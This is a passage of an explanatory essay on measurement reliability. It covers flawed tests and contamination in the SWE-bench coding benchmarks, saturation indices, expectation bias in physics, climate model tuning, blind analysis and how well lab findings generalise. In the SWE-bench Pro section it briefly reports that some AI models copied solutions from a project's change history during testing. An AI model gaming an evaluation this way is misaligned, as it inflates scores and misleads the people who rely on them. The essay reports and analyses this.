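Faulty questions also make scores unreliable, often by lowering them, whereas memorised answers raise them. Both problems affected SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from a bug report or request already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds only if the resulting code passes hidden tests, some of which came with the original fix.

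Some of these tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported its scores when they released a model. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark that month and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), advised others to do the same.

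One reason was that many tests were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the task description did not mention. For example, one test used a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour, such as fixes for two other bugs that the original programmers had dealt with at the same time.

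The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks in the audit. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If none of these could be passed fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the record.

The other reason was contamination, which the faulty tests helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project in question. It had evidently learned this from material published after the fix, though it may have guessed some of the details in the 31 tasks.

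OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. A separate model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so the evidence shows that all three had been trained on some of the material but not how much this raised their scores. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence also shows contamination in its own model.

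OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described it as "contamination-resistant" and said it used code that models had not yet seen. When OpenAI questioned models on it, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI audited those tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

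OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Most of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions, which can make a correct solution fail. Others had tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The agents gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

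Excluding the tasks with lenient tests, 23 to 25% of the benchmark was broken in ways that could make correct solutions fail. If correct solutions to these tasks always failed, the highest possible score would be about 75 to 77%, below the record of 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by inferring what the tests required from the surrounding code, by guessing or by remembering the fix. OpenAI's audit looked for faulty tasks and did not estimate how much each of these contributed to the scores.

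Developers had already noticed signs of memorisation on Pro. Ganhotra quotes footnotes about this from the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both of which still reported Pro scores. Some models also copied solutions from a project's record of past changes, which led the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to drop Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those solutions were available during the test, so removing them from the training data would not have helped.

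Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish which tasks it judged faulty. Other researchers therefore can't check the judgements or rescore models on the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Private test sets and saturation

Keeping test questions secret makes them less likely to end up in training data, but an organiser usually has to send them to a company's servers to test its models. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and held back some extra problems in case the others leaked this way. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Permanent secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding faulty questions. Ganhotra raises this objection to Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it but did not say what the tasks were.

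Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They studied *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models, in 60 language benchmarks. Their index compares the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the standard error of the difference between them:

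$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is near 1 when the top five scores differ by much less than the noise. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Private and public benchmarks had similar index values, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on private test sets alone.

The comparison includes only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out even a fairly large difference. It also uses a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so it cannot show how quickly the scores converged. Older benchmarks had somewhat higher values, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as a sign of repeated optimisation. However, the trend was not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause.

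The index depends heavily on how one calculates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test questions instead of the actual number, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On MATH500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, this gives an index of 0.92. Using the actual number, 500, would give only 0.14, although the difference between first and fifth place would still not be significant at the 95% level. When they checked the effect of using the actual number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed much less.

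The main purpose of a private test set is to prevent inflated scores, and saturation does not measure inflation. A test can guard against inflation and still be saturated. LiveBench regularly replaces questions to limit contamination, yet its saturation index was 0.99, with top scores of around 79%. The leading models may have been about equally good at its tasks. If so, new questions of the same difficulty would not separate them, but a larger or harder test might.

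Scores can also bunch together because the models have mastered the task, or because most of the questions they still fail are faulty. Neither implies that their scores would fall on fresh data. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to separate them, but the leading models did about as well on the fresh questions in GSM1k. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated even though it was far from the top.

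## Adjusting measurements towards an expected value

Unlike a benchmark, the charge of an electron has no answer key. A physicist who measures it can only compare the result with the value that earlier experiments gave or that a theory predicts, so agreement with this accepted value becomes a proxy for being correct. The proxy is much less reliable if researchers look for mistakes after a surprising result but not after an expected one. Such uneven checking pulls results towards the expected value, a distortion called *expectation bias*. It differs from p-hacking, which favours significant effects rather than one particular number.

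### What happens when only surprising results get checked

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the accepted value is 9, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher whose result is more than 1 away from 9 assumes that something went wrong, and repeats the experiment until a result falls between 8 and 10. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ again the normal density and cumulative distribution function, the mean reported value is

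$$10 + \frac{\varphi(-2) - \varphi(0)}{\Phi(0) - \Phi(-2)} = 10 - \frac{0.345}{0.477} \approx 9.28$$

The researcher rejects every attempt that comes out above 10, which is half of them. The reported values also agree more closely than they should, with a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 1. A reader who averages 25 of them and trusts the stated error of 1 will calculate a standard error of 0.2, which puts the true value 3.6 standard errors from the average.

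If the next researchers take 9.28 as the accepted value and follow the same rule, their average will be 9.48, and their successors' average will be 9.63. The reported value moves gradually towards the true one over several generations. Better instruments speed this up. With a standard deviation of 0.25, and a rule that rejects anything more than 0.25 away from 9, only about one attempt in 740 would pass. Most researchers would start to doubt the accepted value long before making that many attempts.

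Researchers rarely just repeat an experiment. They look for a fault and correct it, and the fault is usually real. Suppose an apparatus has one fault that raises the result by 1 and another that lowers it by 1, so the two cancel and it gives the correct value, 10. The researcher finds the fault that raises the result, corrects it, gets 9 and stops looking. The correction was justified, but it made the result less accurate because the other fault remains.

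Checking surprising results carefully is still sensible. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of how far scientific measurements disagree, mentions early claims of faster-than-light neutrinos and of evidence for cosmic inflation. Both were reported at a significance of six standard deviations, and neither survived to publication. The bias arises because results that agree with expectations don't get the same scrutiny.

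### The charge of the electron

The best-known example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's talk *Cargo cult science*. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops fall through air, and got a value that was slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last until they settled at the right value. He thought physicists had looked for a reason to reject a number well above Millikan's, and had looked less hard when their number was close to his.

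SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values. The table shows the individual measurements from 1917 to 1937, excluding reviews that combined earlier work. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
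| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |

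The values rise over the first four entries, but by 1931 they are already slightly above the modern value, and the later oil-drop results lie on both sides of it. This differs from the gradual rise that Feynman described. Wadlund's result is the best candidate for his explanation, because it nearly equals Millikan's and is four of its own standard deviations below the modern value. Bäcklin's first result is also low, but its margin of error includes the modern value.

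The series has no entries between 1917 and 1928, and published values can't show which results people threw away, so the series does not rule out expectation bias. But it gives little support to the story as Feynman told it. The historian Gerald Holton, quoted in the American Physical Society's magazine APS Physics, remarked that nobody improved on Millikan's 1913 result for a decade, which may explain the gap.

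Oil-drop measurements could also agree on a wrong value for an innocent reason. According to a history reproduced by NIST, Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air came almost entirely from a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle error. Anyone who used the same figure would have got a similarly low charge without trying to match Millikan. When physicists recalculated his data with the correct viscosity, the result agreed with the X-ray value.

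In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, the physicist Monwhea Jeng recounts that Millikan claimed to have reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, although his notebook shows that he left some out. The equipment had clearly malfunctioned for some of these, but he excluded a few only because their charge was too far from the value he believed. Leaving those out would have made his results look more consistent, as in the example above, but the low average came from the viscosity value he used.

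### The speed of light and other constants

The evidence is stronger for the speed of light. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces how measurements settled on a value about 17 km/s too low. In 1935, Pease and Pearson, who had completed an experiment begun by Albert Michelson, published 299,774 ± 6 km/s. Three measurements by other physicists over the next six years gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942, Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is about 299,792.5, which is four of Birge's standard deviations above the value he recommended.

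In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results, by six investigators using four different methods, had agreed on average twice as well as their stated errors implied. In the worked example, too, the spread is half of what it should be. Birge's explanation was that an investigator keeps searching for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. A shared instrument cannot easily explain the agreement, because different methods should not all be wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

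Part of the agreement came from a sound correction. Birge adjusted two of the results, 299,764 and 299,768, for the way light travels through air, which raised both to 299,771 and brought them closer to Pease and Pearson's value. He also estimated the ± 6 attached to Pease and Pearson's value himself, using only the observations he judged to be good. If he had used the spread of all their data, the modern value would have been less than one and a half standard deviations from theirs.

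Engineers helped to break the consensus. The accepted speed of light influenced them less because an error in it produced wrong maps. During the Second World War, they located aircraft by timing radar signals and using the speed of light to calculate distances. With the official value, the positions were consistently off. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for surveying, found a similar discrepancy between his radar distances and those measured on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations for other errors before he solved for the speed of light itself and got 299,792.4 km/s. Unknown to him, Mary Jane Camplair's analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s.

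Excessive agreement among contemporaries is different from overconfidence, in which researchers state errors that are too small. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found overconfidence throughout the history of these measurements. According to a summary of their counts on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% confidence intervals, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Overlooking a source of error could produce such figures even if the physicist had no expected value in mind.

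Jeng describes one exception in their data, where the results were too close together. Several laboratories had compared the theoretical unit of electrical resistance with the standard kept by the US National Bureau of Standards. The ratio should be exactly 1 if all calibrations are correct. Given the stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the results would cluster so tightly around 1. The laboratories might have overstated their errors, but this was also the only quantity for which everyone knew the right answer beforehand, which suggests that the expected value may have influenced the results.

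*Not Normal* covers many quantities and finds that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, as one would expect if recent results influenced researchers. Medical studies do not show this pattern. Expectations may matter less there because few medical quantities have a precise accepted value, though Jeng believes that expectation bias in general is worse in medicine than in physics. The pattern in physics could also come from shared methods, since laboratories working at the same time tend to use similar instruments and make similar corrections.

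The bias is clearest in cases where the expected value was wrong and the experiments shared no instrument. In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's *g*-factor, a magnetic property. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Jeng cites the historian Peter Galison's suggestion that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that raised their result and left those that lowered it. Jeng chose such cases to illustrate the bias, so they do not indicate how common it is.

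### Tuning climate models

Climate modellers openly adjust their models towards known observations, and they have good reasons to. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells too large to simulate individual clouds, so it relies on approximate submodels. These have parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) define tuning as adjusting these parameters to bring the whole model into line with chosen aspects of the observed climate, and they consider it essential. Modellers have to choose some value for each parameter, and a poor choice can make the simulated climate drift away from the real one even when nothing disturbs it.

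The harder question is whether climate modellers should also tune a model to the warming since the nineteenth century. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) report doing this with a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*. They lowered its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, an intermediate version had a sensitivity of around 7°C because of how it handled low tropical clouds, and the developers did not think it could match the observed warming. The final version has a sensitivity of 2.77°C.

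A climate scientist on the blog RealClimate thought the developers were probably justified in ruling out such a high sensitivity, given other evidence against it, but not in tuning to a specific value. In a 2015 conference abstract, *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner had themselves described the sensitivity as "systematically tuned to about 3 K". In the blogger's experience, most groups do not tune precisely to the twentieth-century trend or to a given sensitivity, but he wanted them to be clearer about what they do.

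Once a model has been tuned to match the warming record, that record can no longer test it, because it has become what machine learning calls training data. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that a match with past warming is not a purely empirical result if the modellers knew the desired answer in advance. The problem can arise without deliberate tuning. Curry (2016), a climatologist critical of how modellers handle uncertainty, quotes an earlier paper by modellers who admit that once they know of a dataset, they compare their model with it and make decisions based on the comparison. They add that a model that failed to reproduce the twentieth-century climate would probably not get published.

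A match can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that greenhouse gases have added 3 units of heating, and that air pollution, which reflects sunlight, has offset some of it. Model A warms by 0.5°C per unit and assumes that pollution cancels 1 unit. Model B warms by 1°C per unit and assumes that pollution cancels 2. Both reproduce the observed warming of 1°C:

$$0.5 \times (3 - 1) = 1 \times (3 - 2) = 1$$

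If greenhouse heating rises to 5 units and pollution stays the same, model A predicts 2°C and model B predicts 3°C. The past record cannot show which is right, and people will use the models to predict the future.

Tuned models can still be useful, and tuning has limits. The modellers Curry quotes deny that a climate model can readily be adapted to any dataset, and the developers of MPI-ESM1.2 had to change how their model handled clouds because the earlier version warmed too much. Observations that nobody used for tuning, such as the pattern of warming across regions, can still test a model. To identify them, outsiders need a record of what the modellers adjusted and why. Hourdin and colleagues therefore ask for more systematic documentation, and want researchers who compare models to take tuning into account. If ten groups tuned their models to the same warming record, their agreement with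 it is no more independent evidence than the agreement among Birge's eight measurements was.

### Blind analysis

*Blind analysis* prevents researchers from seeing how close they are to the expected answer. In the earlier example, a colleague could secretly add 3.7 to every reading. The researcher sees results around 13.7 and cannot tell how far they are from the accepted value. She looks for faults, corrects them and finalises her analysis before her colleague reveals the number to subtract. Since her decision to stop no longer depends on the distance from 9, the average reported value is 10 if the apparatus has no remaining faults.

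The physicist William Fairbank and his collaborators tried a blind analysis after they seemed to have found free quarks, particles that should carry a third of the electron's charge. They had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small niobium spheres, in units of the electron's charge, using complex calculations to convert the raw data into these figures. As Jeng recounts, they then added a random offset to the data and redid the calculations without knowing its size. When they removed the offset, the charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which fit neither the quark model nor any other major theory.

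Blinding is now established in high-precision physics. Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, where physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups analysed the data separately, each with a further hidden offset in its software. The physicists removed the software offsets once every group had finished, and the clock offset only after they had compared the results and decided to publish. Their result, published in 2021, was 4.2 standard deviations from the theoretical prediction of the time. This order matters because a group that saw the final number before deciding to publish could still shelve it or keep looking for errors.

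Isaac argues that blinding turns a researcher's bias into noise, because the point at which the researcher stops correcting no longer depends on the accepted value. This works for errors that come from wanting a certain answer, but not for an error that everyone shares. If Millikan had analysed his drops blind, he would still have used the wrong viscosity and got a charge that was too low. Blinding also does not check the theory that physicists compare a result with.

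Blind analysis also requires that someone can hide the answer. Climate modellers already know how much the world has warmed, so an offset cannot hide it from them. They can withhold some less familiar observations during development, or fix a model and compare it with the years that follow, which may take decades.

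## Experiments that hold in only one setting

Blind analysis and preregistration stop researchers from steering a result towards the answer they want, but they don't show how far the result extends. Suppose a group finds that a drug calms mice, then repeats the experiment five times with new mice and gets the same answer each time. The fresh-data gap is close to zero. But if all six experiments used one strain of mouse, they can't show whether the drug works on other strains. Laboratory results can have a setting gap too, just as image models lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of pictures.

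Psychologists worried about this long before the recent concern over failed replications. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, a history of social psychology, quotes a researcher named Epstein, who warned during the earlier crisis that even a result that replicates is unlikely to hold if the stimuli change slightly.

### How a precise study can miss the average effect

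Suppose the true effect of a treatment differs between laboratories, with a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.2$ around the average. One laboratory runs a study and estimates the effect with a standard error of $s = 0.1$. Its 95% interval extends $1.96s$ to either side of the estimate. The interval contains the true effect in that laboratory 95% of the time, as it should. The estimate differs from the average over all laboratories for two reasons, sampling error and whatever is peculiar to this laboratory. If both are normally distributed, the interval contains the average effect with probability

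$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}\right) - 1$$

with $\Phi$ as before. This comes to about 62%. If the laboratory uses four times as many animals, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the probability drops to about 37%.

The estimate improves slightly, as its standard deviation around the average effect falls from 0.224 to 0.206. But the interval is now half as wide, and its centre is still typically about 0.2 from the average.

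| The 95% interval contains | Standard error 0.1 | Standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The true effect in the same laboratory | 95% | 95% |
| The average effect over all laboratories | 62% | 37% |
| The estimate from an equally large repeat in the same laboratory | 83% | 83% |
| The estimate from an equally large repeat in another laboratory | 46% | 26% |

A laboratory that repeats only its own work has no reason to suspect the 26% figure, because its own results show 83%. It also can't estimate $\tau$, which requires results from at least one other laboratory.

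The same arithmetic applies to stimuli, strains or experimenters. Statisticians call a factor *random* if the analysis treats the cases in the study as a sample from a larger population, and *fixed* if it treats them as the only cases of interest. Most psychologists treat their participants as random and nearly everything else as fixed. The resulting intervals are correct for the stimuli and laboratory used, but the question in the paper's title is usually broader.

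### One set of pictures for a whole field

Sometimes a whole field uses the same stimuli. Grootswagers and Robinson (2021), in *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, describe a set of 92 cut-out pictures of animals, people, places and things. A 2008 study used them to compare human brain scans with recordings from monkey brains, and found strikingly similar patterns. In 2014 another team chose the same pictures, to make comparison easier, and recorded people's responses with fMRI, which shows where in the brain activity occurs, and MEG, which shows when. The team made its data public. By 2021 Grootswagers and Robinson had counted more than 35 publications based on these pictures or recordings.

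Studies with this set of pictures often report that the brain responds very differently to animate and inanimate things. But many of the animate pictures contain faces, and faces look alike, so the animate pictures resemble one another more than the inanimate ones do. A brain region that responded only to visual similarity would also separate the two groups. The contrast is less prominent in studies that controlled for such differences. Some of the labels are also doubtful. A picture of hair is labelled a "human body", and a cut-out figurine of a wolf is labelled animate.

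Testing new volunteers would not expose this problem, because they would see the same faces and the contrast would replicate for as long as researchers kept using those pictures. Reusing the recordings adds a risk of adaptive overfitting, because researchers developed and chose their analysis methods on them. Recordings from a new group looking at the same pictures would reveal any such overfitting. In benchmark terms, reusing the recordings widens the fresh-data gap, and reusing the pictures widens the setting gap.

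Grootswagers and Robinson did not rerun any of the 35 studies on new data, and they say they don't mean to refute those studies. Some of the studies had already confirmed their conclusions on other datasets. So the paper documents heavy reuse and a plausible confound, but not how many findings are wrong. Grootswagers and Robinson also support public data, and attribute the heavy reuse partly to the shortage of similar datasets. They think a shared dataset is right for comparing the performance of models, but would prefer a different one.

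### Yarkoni's argument and Lakens's reply

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that much of psychology has this problem. One of his examples is a study in which people read words related to cleanliness, or neutral words, and then judge how wrong certain actions are. From a significant difference, the researchers might conclude that "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments". His argument against doing so has roughly these steps:

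1. Most hypotheses in psychology are verbal, but researchers evaluate them with inferential statistics.
2. A statistical test can support a verbal hypothesis only if the two refer to roughly the same set of possible observations.
3. The test allows generalisation only over the factors that it treats as random, which are usually the participants.
4. The verbal hypothesis covers far more. It concerns cleanliness and moral judgement in general, whatever the words, the stories or the laboratory.
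5. A significant result therefore often gives the hypothesis little support, and a model that treated the other factors as random would show much more uncertainty.

The last step depends on how much effects really vary between words, stories and laboratories. If $\tau$ is small compared with $s$, treating these factors as fixed makes little difference.

The psychologist Daniel Lakens reviewed Yarkoni's article for the journal and published the review on his blog. He objected that psychologists propose a theory, derive a prediction and test it, rather than starting from observations and generalising. Someone can usefully propose that eating ice cream makes people happy without claiming that this holds for every flavour. If bacon ice cream turns out to be an exception, the theory becomes more detailed. On this view, researchers repeat an experiment with new people and procedures to give the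 theory more chances to fail, not to collect a sample of settings.

Lakens also had practical objections. He argued that the factors that might matter are endless, and that a model with all of them would be too uncertain to be informative. Researchers therefore have to judge which factors to include, and can sometimes reasonably leave out even differences between participants. He mentions a perception study whose participants were its two authors and five paid volunteers, on the assumption that one person's senses work much like another's. He also wanted data on how much damage the usual practice does. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a later commentary by Lakens and colleagues, adds that researchers can't sample from the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept because they can't define that set.

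Yarkoni replied in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that the reasoning Lakens defends is not valid deduction. A theory can correctly predict a result and still be false. Yarkoni compares the reasoning to arguing that if God loves us all, the sky will be blue, and the sky is blue, so God loves us all. A failed prediction can count against a theory, but psychologists mostly treat successful predictions as support. To justify that, they need a different premise, which is that the result would be unlikely if the theory were false.

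Defending that premise means ruling out other explanations, such as the cleanliness words differing from the neutral words in some irrelevant way. It also means saying which population the p-value refers to, and whether the theory is about that population. According to Yarkoni, anyone who uses inferential statistics has already accepted this inductive step. He says he asked Lakens several times for a psychological experiment that would almost certainly have failed if its theory were false. He received one, on sleep deprivation and self-control, but thought many other explanations could account for its result.

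Yarkoni seems right about experiments with a single set of stimuli. If a quirk of the stimuli could have produced the result, the experiment was not a hard test of the theory, even by Lakens's standard. Lakens is right that no sample of settings can establish a universal claim, and that someone has to decide which factors are worth varying. They disagree more about philosophy than about practice, since Lakens considered almost all of Yarkoni's practical proposals good.

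*Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), another commentary on Yarkoni's article, holds that generalisation comes from theories that explain what the observations have in common. It argues that past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour because people act differently once they learn something new. Generalising from theory works well where theories are precise, which is why an engineer doesn't need to test gravity in every city. But few theories in social psychology are specific enough to predict where an effect will stop holding, and until they are, researchers have to find out by testing it in other settings.

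### How much effects vary between stimuli

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) provides some of the data that Lakens asked for. Uri Simonsohn, one of the psychologists who ran the p-hacking simulation, reanalysed published experiments one stimulus at a time. In one experiment, participants read 20 pairs of stories and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal another person's secret misdeed. On average, they found it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional. The effect was individually significant for 11 of the 20 pairs.

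In the story with the largest effect, a man cuts himself either on purpose, to deal with emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the secret to get him help, not to have him punished. If so, the effect is real and would replicate, but it has nothing to do with the theory.

In the other experiment, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The original paper concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But about half of the individual partners showed a significant effect. Students chose one man 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one. Since the average effect was close to zero, other partners must have shown the opposite effect. The researchers did not share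 the photographs, so Simonsohn could not look for the reason.

He picked these experiments to illustrate a method, so they don't show how common such variation is. A story without a significant effect may have had too few answers to show one. But large variation between stimuli does occur, and an average can hide it.

Simonsohn and his co-authors reach a different conclusion from Yarkoni. They would choose stimuli to check that the effect occurs for the proposed reason, whereas earlier advice treats stimuli as a sample and recommends dozens or hundreds. They think five to ten are often enough if researchers choose them well and look at each result separately.

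### The standardisation fallacy

Animal researchers narrow their settings on purpose, whereas psychologists often fix their stimuli out of convenience. When all the mice have the same genes, age and housing, their responses vary less, so a study needs fewer of them to detect an effect. According to *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, researchers also do this to avoid confounding factors and to make institutes easier to compare. Under ethical regulations, scientists should not duplicate animal experiments unnecessarily, but *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* points out that this rule assumes other laboratories would get the same result.

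Hanno Würbel, who works on animal welfare at the University of Bern, used the term *standardisation fallacy* for the belief that stricter standardisation makes results more reproducible. Each laboratory has its own caretakers, handling and microbes. If every laboratory makes its own conditions more uniform, $s$ falls but $\tau$ stays the same, so each result becomes more precise but applies to a narrower set of conditions. The fall from 62% to 37% in the worked example shows this effect.

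The neurogeneticist John Crabbe and his colleagues had tried to remove $\tau$ as well. They ran the same behavioural tests on several strains of mice in three North American laboratories and made everything they could think of identical. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* recounts that the supplier shipped the animals on the same day and the experimenters all wore the same kind of gloves. Some results agreed well across the laboratories, including how much the mice moved and how much they liked tasty solutions. For anxiety, the differences between strains still varied from one laboratory to another, and *The Snark was a Boojum* notes that even their direction could change.

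Richter and colleagues went back to mice that several laboratories had already tested and regrouped them into mixed groups. To see why mixing might help, suppose a drug works only in young mice, and one laboratory uses only young mice while another uses only old ones. The first finds a strong effect and the second finds none. If each had used half young and half old mice, both would have found an effect about half as large, and either could have noticed that age mattered.

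### Several laboratories instead of one

Mixing ages deals only with age, while running one experiment in several laboratories mixes all the differences between them, including those nobody has identified. In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), Voelkl, Vogt, Würbel and colleagues estimated the benefit with simulations that used the results of 440 animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Different laboratories had run these studies independently, with different strains, ages and housing.

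The researchers simulated experiments in one laboratory and in several, with the same total number of animals, and counted how often an experiment's 95% interval contained the true effect. *Reproducible preclinical research*, an introduction to the work, explains that they took the true effect to be the one estimated from all the studies of that treatment combined. Single-laboratory experiments often missed it, and larger single-laboratory experiments missed it even more often. Spreading the animals over two to four laboratories raised the share of intervals containing the true effect by up to 42 percentage points. The largest improvement came from adding a second laboratory.

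The worked example behaves in the same way. If $m$ laboratories share the original number of animals, the standard deviation of the estimate around the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + s^2}$$

which is 0.224 for one laboratory, 0.173 for two and 0.141 for four. A single laboratory with an unlimited number of animals could only get down to 0.2. Two laboratories with the original number therefore do better than one laboratory with all the mice in the world. The formula also suggests how to read the finding that larger studies were "less accurate". Their estimates probably did not move further from the truth, but their intervals became too narrow to reach it.

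The 42-point figure is a maximum, and there are two other reasons for some caution about it. First, the benchmark for the true effect comes from the same literature, so if researchers tended to publish lucky results, the simulations tested whether experiments could reproduce an inflated number. Second, studies that laboratories designed independently probably differ more than experiments in a joint project with a common plan, so adding another laboratory to a joint project would probably help less.

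### Varying conditions within a laboratory

Few groups can recruit three others for every experiment, so researchers have looked for ways to get the benefit in a single laboratory. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports a test with six laboratories and six breeding sites. In the standardised version, each laboratory ordered all its mice from one site, and no two laboratories used the same site. In the mixed version, each ordered mice in equal proportions from the other five sites. The researchers measured 14 outcomes, including body weight, blood values and behaviour in a maze.

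Mixing the breeding sites did not make the laboratories agree any better, probably because breeding site had little effect on most outcomes, while the laboratory had more. If breeding site accounted for a tenth of the variance between laboratories in the worked example, mixing five sites would remove about four fifths of that tenth and lower $\tau$ only from 0.200 to 0.192. Mixing helps only if researchers pick a factor that causes much of the disagreement, and they often don't know which factors do.

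Varying the time of testing has given more encouraging results. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reports a gain from testing animals at different times, and *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population* supports dividing one experiment into several "mini-experiments". A plausible explanation is that many conditions change together over time, such as the people on duty or the noise in the building, so varying the testing time reproduces more of the differences between laboratories than varying the breeding site does.

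A drawback of variation is that mixed animals respond less uniformly, which raises $s$ unless the analysis compares treated and untreated animals within each batch. For a first search among many drugs, a group may reasonably prefer a sensitive standardised experiment, and vary the conditions only for the few drugs that look promising.

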